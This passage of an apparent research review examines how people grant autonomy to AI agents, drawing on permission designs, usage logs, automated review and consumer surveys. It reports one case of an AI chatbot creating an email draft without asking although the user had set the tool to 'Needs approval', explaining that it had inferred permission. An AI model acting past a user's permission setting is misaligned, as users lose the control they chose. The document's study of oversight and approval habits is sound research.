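With this design, the user makes a few decisions at the start and corrections later. Its basic weakness is that the program learns what people choose, including their mistakes. If a user overshares, the program will overshare on her behalf, and she will see fewer approval requests that might make her notice.

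### An agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to actions. Hedwig is a programming agent that adjusts how often it asks based on its user's behavior. The researchers surveyed 21 software engineers beforehand, and 11 preferred to check in at important milestones, while 2 preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The developer can state absolute limits in plain language, such as never writing to a certain folder. Hedwig shows its interpretation of the rule, and once the developer confirms it, conventional software outside the language model enforces it. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Each new decision by the developer adjusts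 the model's weights. Hedwig becomes less likely to request approval for actions on a file after five approvals for that file, and more likely after three denials.

In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig silently takes actions that score above 0.90, takes those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them in a summary afterwards, and asks the user only about those below 0.20. Horvitz's email program, by contrast, asked its user in the uncertain middle range. Acting first and reporting later suits code, which a developer can usually restore, but would be a poor policy for payments. Hedwig does not yet take reversibility into account.

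Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer and 20 by a permissive one, then ran two small programming tasks once for each developer. They have not tested it with users. Another language model judged when a question was needed. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six questions and covered all four changes that needed one. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, covered two. For the permissive developer, no questions were needed, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. With 11 changes in all, the test shows little more than that the mechanism runs and leans towards caution. The count of questions also leaves out Claude Code's standard permission prompts.

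As the paper defines the weights, the cautious developer's history made Hedwig more likely to pass risky kinds of change without asking, and the permissive developer's history made it less likely. This is puzzling, and the paper may have the sign reversed. If it doesn't, the model was learning the opposite of what it should have from the most important feature.

Even if the model learned perfectly, a developer who approves requests out of habit would teach it to stop asking, including about actions she would have refused had she read the request. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, and it lets her withdraw trust on one topic, such as changes to a program's public interface, without erasing the rest. But she would have to notice a problem before withdrawing trust.

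### Choosing the moment to check

Another approach changes only the timing of the user's checks. Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Most (77%) disagreed that these checks disrupted their work. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had only the latest steps to review.

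Checks along the way cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Most of the benefit thus comes from an early check, which also makes sense if many early errors come from a misunderstood request.

The average saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Every task in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for the agent, about a third of tasks would finish without one. In those tasks, the extra checks would take time without catching any errors. The agent also got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, and a more accurate agent would leave fewer errors to catch.

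Users may not accept the model's recommended timing. Participants wanted more checks for an elaborate job like trip planning and were happy to check a grocery order only at the end, but the model recommended frequent checks for shopping because the agent often failed at it. People seemed to consider the stakes or the apparent difficulty, which the model leaves out. Under its schedule, the agent could therefore send the traveller's email two steps before her next check. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems, which brings back the problem of identifying those actions.

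### What existing systems offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They assessed the designs but did not measure how well any of them protects people.

The proposals have three aims. Twelve try to keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforce them predictably, either with conventional software or by asking the user. No proposal fully achieves all three. For example, a traveller can write "don't spend much", but a model then has to decide what that means. A rule that software can apply exactly, such as a price limit for each airline and fare class, takes longer to write and may not cover the next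 trip.

Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent permission requests and automated review that they could neither inspect nor adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that required permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. OpenAI now documents several permission levels for connected apps, so this has probably changed. The researchers could not set permissions at all in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

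The Claude chatbot let users set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. When asked why, it said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is private and easy to delete, so skipping the question did no harm and saved a click. But the user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee that the chatbot would ask first, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

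Users also need to be able to change their minds. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them alter or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others turn a single decision into a lasting rule that the user cannot prevent or reverse. Commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw permission for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without that permission, but reopened sessions still had it. A user who becomes more cautious after a mistake, as some of the people training the imaginary assistant seemed to, would have to abandon such a session to act on that caution.

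## What usage records show about the autonomy people grant

People who turn off permission prompts on their own computers put their own files at risk, which nobody had to do in the simulated day or the test with dangerous commands. Deployed products log millions of these choices, but the companies that keep the logs decide what to count and publish. Most public figures on permissions come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measures.

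### Sessions and single actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, where it could see only the tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message.

| Finding | What Anthropic counted | Basis |
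|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve rises from about 20% to over 40% | Claude Code sessions without any manual approval, for users with fewer than 50 sessions and for users with 750 | Product logs |
| Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% | Turns that the user stopped, for users with around 10 sessions and for more experienced users | Product logs |
| 73% appear to have a human involved | 998,481 tool calls, picked at random from customers' agents | Claude's judgment of each call |
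| 0.8% appear irreversible | The same tool calls | Claude's judgment of each call |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify tool calls because privacy rules kept its researchers from reading customers' data. The researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. When Claude classified a tool call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It also can't see whether customers review an agent's work afterwards.

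Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, which give an agent more chances to misunderstand what they want.

The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so the share of tasks that carry a permanent risk could be much higher. If every task took 125 tool calls and ended with one irreversible email, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every task would have an irreversible outcome. Long programming jobs with many file edits also count for more in a sample of calls, and software engineering made up nearly half of this one. Claude judged which calls were reversible, a question on which the people who graded phone actions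 often disagreed. Some of the calls were probably simulated, since Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests.

### What people approve and reject

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March report. It also reported that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule to allow certain commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command outright. Another 43% allow everything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad.

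Anthropic says an approval rate this high suggests that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but careful reviewers could produce the same rate. If an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, as in the worked example, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and so does a reviewer who refuses 2% at random. Telling the two apart requires planted errors, like those in the controlled test from the same announcement.

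The approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, so the share of refusals more than halved. Anthropic does not describe the two samples, so the cause is unclear. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. Automated review also became available between the two reports, and the people who kept approving by hand may differ from those who switched.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more, but the gap may also arise because a plan contains many decisions. If users object to each step as often as they refuse a single request, and the steps are independent, they will reject 39% of 16-step plans. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary part of planning. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who doesn't approve a plan can keep planning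 and tell Claude what to change. Participants in the plan-checking experiment mostly trusted flawed plans, so there is little reason to assume that the other 61% of plans were sound.

### Trust or convenience?

In February, Anthropic described the rise in auto-approve as "a steady accumulation of trust". It argued that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions would then reflect active monitoring. Six months later, the company described people who approve requests by reflex. Both accounts could be true, since someone might tire of prompts and then find a better way to supervise. Both also support Anthropic's view that approving every action is a poor safeguard.

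Users' reasons for interrupting an agent are weak evidence of vigilance. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous or unauthorized action, although some interruptions of that kind may be counted as corrections, and the list leaves out about a third of all interruptions. Users who interrupt are evidently present and steering the work, but they may not notice when an agent exceeds its authority.

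A change of supervision style also can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. As users gain experience, auto-approved sessions grow from 20% to 40% of sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. For the first change to explain all of the second, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others, assuming that both kinds of session have equally many turns and that the interruption rate within each kind stays the same. A gap that large is possible, but Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People interrupt more on tasks that Claude classified as more complex.

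Differences in who keeps using the agent can also raise the share of auto-approvers among experienced users, even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers will make up 40% of the people who get there. The study includes only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five sessions a day or more. Such people are unusual, and those who hate approval prompts may be especially likely to use the agent that much.

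The product also improved in the months between a user's first session and her 750th, so she may have been responding to a better agent rather than to her own experience with it. Claude Code required manual approval by default throughout the study, so some new users may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a few weeks to find the setting.

The standing rules suggest that people grant permissions more for convenience than because they have checked the agent's work. A programmer who has watched the agent run her tests fifty times has grounds to allow that command. But a rule that allows all Python programs covers many things she has never seen the agent do. She may have written it because a narrower rule was tedious to maintain, or because she works in a sandbox where a mistake would do little harm.

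Convenience therefore probably explains part of the change, but the published figures can't show how much. Companies could learn more from the records they already hold by following the same users over time. If trust drives the change, we would expect people to tighten their settings after a serious error, at least for that kind of action, and to keep approving irreversible actions by hand long after they stop approving edits to files. If they are mainly avoiding prompts, we would expect them to loosen control fastest after days with many prompts, however well the agent has performed.

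### Harm in flagged sessions

Automated review could be safer than manual approval even if people choose it out of impatience. Anthropic tried to test this on real work from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

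Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic says the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic does not say how often its monitoring flagged each kind of session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automated review. The 6.3% would then be 63 harmful sessions and the 2.4% would be 72, so automated review would have more harmful sessions. The ranking reverses if the monitoring flags sessions with automated review more than about 2.6 times as often. It might flag them more often because they run longer and contain more actions. If it flags them less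 often than sessions with manual approval, the advantage of automated review is larger than Anthropic's figures imply.

Users also chose between the two settings, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who checks each action himself when a session touches live systems. Harm of level 7 happens on live systems, so manual approval would look dangerous in this comparison even if it prevented some of the damage.

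The grading is also uncertain because a model classified what was harmful and what the user had requested, and the reviewing model in Claude Code makes similar classifications. If both models miss the same kinds of harm, the grading will not count the harms that the reviewer let through. Anthropic could reduce most of these problems by randomly assigning willing users to one setting or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

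### A new default

Automated review was optional when Anthropic launched it in March 2026, and manual approval remained the default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). The default then changed in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Automated review becomes available in Claude Code on Team plans if an administrator agrees |
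| August 14 | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans |
| October 22 | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week |
| By early November | It is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan |
| November 4 | A tool that helps developers set up new agents gives those agents' built-in tools automated review unless the developer opts out |

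The last change, which appears in release notes from Anthropic (2026), has exceptions. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. So do most unattended runs, in which Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance. People who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

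The product also encourages people to switch to automated review when a prompt is most annoying. Where automated review is available, a request to run a command can include an option to approve the command and turn on automated review for the rest of the session. Some of the later growth in automated review will come from this button and from people who never open the settings.

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Removing most permission prompts would produce much of that increase even if nobody trusted the agent more, so a rise in measured autonomy from August on is poor evidence that trust has risen. The change does let researchers usefully compare people who joined shortly before August 14 with people who joined shortly after. If each group mostly keeps the setting it started with, the default matters more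 than experience.

According to Anthropic's documentation, automated review also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. The reviewing model may block a dangerous action, but it can't determine which of two reasonable designs the user wants.

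### Beyond coding and beyond one company

Programmers can test an agent's work and restore earlier versions of their files, so their habits may not carry over to shopping or email. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader group, users of Perplexity's Comet browser, which contains an agent that can operate websites and connected apps. The data cover July 9 to October 22, 2025, and include millions of users. To find out what people delegated, the researchers had a model classify every request for action made by a random sample of 100,000 agent users. The sample excluded business accounts and private browsing. The model's labels for specific tasks matched the reference labels for 81% of 1,000 test requests.

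Productivity made up 36% of requests to Comet, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Personal use accounted for 55%. The most common tasks were help with course exercises (9%), summarizing research (7%), creating or editing documents (7%), searching for products (6%) and searching for research (6%). Comet can also make purchases, book things and message other people, but none of these was among the most common tasks.

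Most people look for products more often than they buy them, with or without an agent, so the requests alone don't show that users were cautious. Users may still have kept consequential actions for themselves, as the studies of reversibility would suggest. To find out, researchers would have to compare the requests with what the same people did by hand. They could, for instance, take purchases that began with the agent's product search and calculate how often users let the agent complete them.

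Comet users also faced a different choice from Claude Code users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet proceeds on its own once a user starts it, whereas ChatGPT's agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. A cautious user could avoid giving Comet a risky task, but researchers could not tell from records of her requests whether she would have delegated it with an approval step.

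Yang and colleagues also report that the average user with access from the first day made nine times as many requests for action as the average user who got access on October 2. They link this to the usual tendency of early adopters to use a new technology most. But the first group had up to 105 days to make those requests and the second had 20, so the difference per day is less than twofold. Over time, requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, but this doesn't show whether people accepted higher stakes.

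In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records to study how much work people delegate. They found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not using it for software development. But of the people who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those in organizations. People who use agents are still a small and unusual group, so their choices may not predict what others will allow.

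Heavy use also makes it impossible to watch everything agents do as they work. In one week of June, 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff who used Codex had at least five agents running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents worked a combined 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Employees at that level must check results afterwards or rely on the agents to ask questions. OpenAI's staff know the technology unusually well and have no limit on their use, so they are a poor guide to ordinary users.

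Automated review also leaves little for users to decide at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The company says its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats with automated review turned on. Neither rate measures how often someone should have stepped in. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) also points out that studies of usage focus on platforms based in the United States, with limited evidence from Chinese or other services.

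### Do people grant less autonomy than models can handle?

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The length rose smoothly, without jumping when new models appeared, so Anthropic infers that users could have let earlier models run for longer.

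This inference is weak. Users may switch to a new model gradually, which would blur any jump. A turn can also take longer because the agent is slow, or less time because a better agent finishes sooner. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, which suggests that the figure depends partly on who uses the product.

Anthropic also compares these times with an estimate from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. Also, if an agent fails half the time, e in the checking formula is 0.5, and a user who checks its work frequently isn't missing an opportunity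 to give it more autonomy.

The company's internal data offer some support for the idea that people leave some of an agent's capability unused. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so less supervision evidently did not prevent better results. But a better model would also produce both changes, in which case employees were using new capability as it arrived.

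Johnston and colleagues use a measure closer to METR's. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex, in a small sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed training on their data. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures don't show how often users sent such requests or whether Codex succeeded. Still, if people were holding back in December, many had begun to ask for much more by May.

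The product can determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in which people began with nearly identical requests to two Perplexity products. Computer, an agent, worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, while Search, an assistant that answers questions, did so for 33 seconds. Users of Computer devoted more of their later requests to checking and extending the work. People who chose Search were not necessarily unwilling to let an agent work alone, since some may only have wanted a quick answer.

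The idea of unused autonomy also assumes that an agent's competence determines how much authority it should have. The traveller might have interrupted the agent several times because she underestimated it, or simply because she wanted to write to her client herself. A company's logs would show the same short session in either case.

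## Surveys of what people say they would let an agent do

Usage records cover only people who already have an agent and the tasks they choose to give it. Surveys can also cover people who have never used one and tasks that no product yet handles well. The drawback is that respondents don't have to act on their answers, so someone can say she would let an agent spend $250 without handing over any money.

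### Everyday tasks

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI before, and more than half used language models at least daily, so they were probably keener on AI than the general public. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, chosen at random from the five tasks in that area. For each task, they rated how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

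| Area | One of its five tasks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Finding and booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting lighting and temperature | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling or renewing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication doses | 1.95 |
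| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of the ratings and none of it in 16%. Personal finance divided them most evenly, with 17% choosing the entire task and 19% none. People wanted a lot of help with travel, but the median respondent would pay only $5 to have a travel task automated, compared with $10 across all tasks.

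The averages are weak evidence of how much authority people would give an agent, because most of the tasks involve no action that reaches anyone else. The five travel tasks include packing lists and restaurant recommendations, and only booking would clearly involve spending money. The communication tasks include drafting, translating and summarizing, so their high rating is consistent with the students' objections when OpenClaw sent an email they had not seen. Each task received only about 58 ratings, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare tasks reliably.

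People who wanted any help also described how the AI should do the task. They asked it to carry out the task in 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, asked for help or suggestions in 66%, and asked for both in 26%. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person makes the final decision. One respondent, for example, wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But people explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the answers. The question did not mention approval, so others may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it.

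Wheeler and colleagues gave some respondents a list of reasons for wanting or refusing automation, but they do not report how often people chose each one. The best evidence on reasons is therefore a statistical model of which factors were associated with the delegation ratings. Trust had the strongest association, with each extra point on a five-point scale going with about 0.47 points more delegation when other factors were held constant. However, respondents rated how much they trusted an AI agent to complete the task for them, which is close to rating their willingness to delegate it, so the association is less informative than its size suggests.

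People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after controlling for the other factors.

How much the task affected the well-being of respondents or people they cared about also made no difference. This may not conflict with the prediction that people delegate less when more is at stake, because a task can be important even when a mistake would do little harm. For example, a workout plan may matter a great deal to someone who can change it the next day.

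### How much control workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46% of the tasks, workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The average reached 4 ("a lot") for only 7% of tasks. When workers rated a task at or above the midpoint, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69% of cases). They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs. In the arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks scored above the midpoint.

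The researchers also asked workers about human involvement, on a scale from H1, where the AI handles the task alone, to H5, where the AI needs continuous human involvement to function. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and less for the remaining 25.6%.

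Shao and colleagues interpret this as a wish for more control than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes will say it needs close supervision, even if she wants to be rid of the task. So the workers and the experts may disagree about how competent AI is rather than about how much control people should keep. Wheeler and colleagues used nearly the same wording for what they call desired collaboration, which could explain why it had no independent link with how much people wanted to delegate.

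In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that delegation depends on four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the machine. They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, half about tasks people would do themselves and half about tasks they would ask someone else to do. Respondents chose among no AI, AI assistance with a human leading, AI leading and asking the human for suggestions or confirmation, and full automation.

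On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), none of the 100 tasks had an average closest to 4. For most tasks, which had five answers each, at least three people would have had to choose 4 to produce such an average. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, reading a bedtime story to one's child 1.8, and serving on a jury 1.4. Trust in the machine's ability again had the strongest link with delegation, with correlations of 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. Neither risk nor motivation had a statistically reliable link.

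Respondents disagreed widely, which these averages don't show. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most divisive tasks. If people differ this much, any default permission setting will be wrong for many users.

### How wording changes the answer

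In surveys about shopping, a small change of wording can move an agent several steps along the way from recommending a product to buying it. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries in January 2026. Its report, by Wright and Oteh (2026), *Talk to my AI agent*, is the source of three widely repeated figures, and the trade magazine Chain Store Age gives the conditions attached to each:

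- 74% were open to an agent handling tasks such as negotiating deals, resolving complaints and renewing subscriptions, as long as they stayed in full control.
- 32% would let an agent make the final choice of product within limits such as price, before they paid for it themselves.
- 9% would let an agent shop autonomously and complete the purchase.

The 74% is weak evidence that people will give an agent authority, because someone who stays in full control gives up very little. The same survey also found that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Since only 9% would let an agent complete purchases autonomously, many of these people presumably wouldn't give their best friend that power either. Yet Accenture's *Talk to my AI agent* (2026), a web summary of the report, says consumers are ready to delegate everything up to "fully autonomous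 agentic purchases". Accenture advises companies on digital commerce, so it benefits if those companies think customers are about to start using agents.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises marketers, drew a more cautious conclusion from a survey of 322 US consumers. In it, 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies and 28% their choices of personal electronics. At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap goods such as household supplies. In a random sample of this size, the 11% would have a margin of error of about three points. The 11% is well below Accenture's 32%, but Accenture's respondents would have set the limits and paid for the product themselves.

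Other companies have asked Americans whether AI may buy things for them. Visa, which wants to process agents' payments, commissioned a Harris Poll of 2,065 people, and one of its executives, Forestell (2026), published the results in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*. The magazine Chain Store Age reported a survey by the coupon website CouponFollow, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported one by the marketing agency Croud. The polling company YouGov has less to gain from a high result, but it prepared the survey behind its 42% figure with a guest who expects agents to make shopping more efficient.

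| Sponsor | Reported by | What people accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (16 countries) | Chain Store Age | An agent shops and completes purchases autonomously | 9% |
| YouGov | YouGov | AI places orders | 14% |
| YouGov | YouGov | AI spends at least some money without approval | 20% |
| Visa | Forestell | Generative AI handles payments | 23% |
| YouGov | YouGov | AI makes purchases ("very" or "somewhat" likely to allow it) | 42% |
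| CouponFollow | Chain Store Age | AI makes purchases | 45% |
| Visa | Forestell | Generative AI handles payments, with Visa securing them | 61% |
| Croud | ConsumerAffairs | AI buys something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

The 20% is everyone except the 56% who would not let AI shop for them at all and the 24% who would approve every transaction. YouGov's 42% is twice as high, partly because "somewhat likely" is an easy answer and "make purchases" could include purchases the user approves. In a YouGov survey described in EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*, 28% of those likely to use a shopping agent would still need to approve purchases of any amount. If the same share of the 42% would too, that is about 12% of Americans, which leaves 30% who are likely to let AI buy things without approving every purchase. YouGov published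 these figures in different articles, so some of the remaining gap may be due to the timing of the surveys.

Mentioning Visa raised trust from 23% to 61%. Respondents may have been responding to reversibility, assuming that a card company would refund a mistaken purchase, or they may simply have been expressing trust in Visa. The result suggests that people care who backs a payment, but Visa has an obvious interest in that finding.

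The gap between Croud's 69% and YouGov's 20% is harder to explain, because both surveys asked about spending without approval. Their samples or answer options probably differed a great deal. YouGov's figure is safer to rely on, because YouGov is a pollster and its respondents could say they wanted to approve every transaction.

According to Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of online adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. Their main concerns were losing control, errors and who would be liable for them, whether they could trust the agent's decisions, and data security. Some were comfortable with an agent that fills a shopping cart. Forrester also sells advice to companies, but it has no payment product to promote.

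Outside shopping, a university survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* also found people more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than making them. For instance, 34% would let it assist with hiring but not make the final decision. When YouGov asked what people would let AI do without human oversight, the most popular task was negotiating the price of a major purchase, and only 28% would definitely or probably allow that. Some of these questions concern decisions AI would make about people, such as whether to hire them, so they measure more than willingness to delegate.

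### A $250 purchase that can be returned

None of these surveys tested reversibility directly, but one by RTB House, an advertising company based in Warsaw, did. In June and July 2026, the company used the survey platform Cint to question 1,840 people in four countries (the US, the UK, Japan and France). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it asked them whether they would be comfortable giving an AI tool up to $250 of their own money to buy an item that met their requirements. The table shows the share of Americans who said yes.

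| Generation | Seven days to return the item | No return guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 35% | 32% |
| Millennials | 42% | 34% |
| Gen X | 29% | 24% |
| Baby boomers | 22% | 11% |

The return guarantee made people in every generation more willing to accept the purchase, as the theory of checking predicts. It mattered most to baby boomers, whose willingness halved without it. But most people gave the same answer either way. If everyone who would accept the purchase without a guarantee would also accept it with one, the guarantee changed the answers of only 8% of millennials, and 58% refused in both cases.

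The annotators in Shimizu and colleagues' shopping study reacted much more strongly, and nearly all wanted to confirm a final sale first. They could choose to confirm, whereas RTB House's respondents could only say whether they were comfortable. Having no guarantee is also vaguer than a final sale, because a shopper may assume the store would take the item back anyway. Even with a guarantee, she must still notice the mistake and send the item back within a week.

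When RTB House asked which safeguards would make people more comfortable, 35% chose human approval before checkout, 31% the ability to cancel immediately afterwards, and 28% free or simple returns. Retail Dive reported the first figure as the share who would prefer a human to review transactions, which is a different claim. People who find approval reassuring may still not want an agent to shop for them, and those who trust the agent completely may not need any safeguard.

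RTB House sells retargeting, advertising aimed at shoppers who have already visited a website. It says in its report, *Agentic Commerce*, that AI makes people take longer to decide and that this makes retargeting more important. The question about returns is less closely tied to what the company sells, but the report contains errors. PPC Land found that two charts on another question appear to have swapped labels. The figures for other countries are also in doubt, because RTB House reports that 27% of millennials outside the United States would delegate without the return window, while PPC Land gives 27% with the window and 20% without it. The two sources agree on the American figures, though each figure may have a margin of error of about six points if half the respondents were American and the generations were equally large.

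### Why people may do something else

Most surveys that cover both use and willingness measure them for different tasks. In Visa's poll, 72% had used an AI assistant to find products and 23% trusted AI with payments. In CouponFollow's, 69% had used an AI shopping assistant and 45% were comfortable letting AI make purchases. These figures fit the pricing experiment, in which more people signed up for an algorithm's advice than let it set their prices. These two surveys don't show how many people who say they would let an agent pay have done so.

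Shao and colleagues compared workers' desire for automation with use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. An even spread across the 104 occupations would have given them nearly 10%. But occupations differ in size, and some employers may not allow chatbots. Shao and colleagues had also asked workers about a system that could do the whole task. Chatbots in early 2025 often could not, so a worker who wanted a task automated had little reason to use one.

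People answering questions about a hypothetical agent also don't have to set it up or deal with its mistakes. In another Gartner survey, 54% of people who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them, and 62% said the information had wasted their time. Some of these people may like using a shopping agent less than they like the idea of one.

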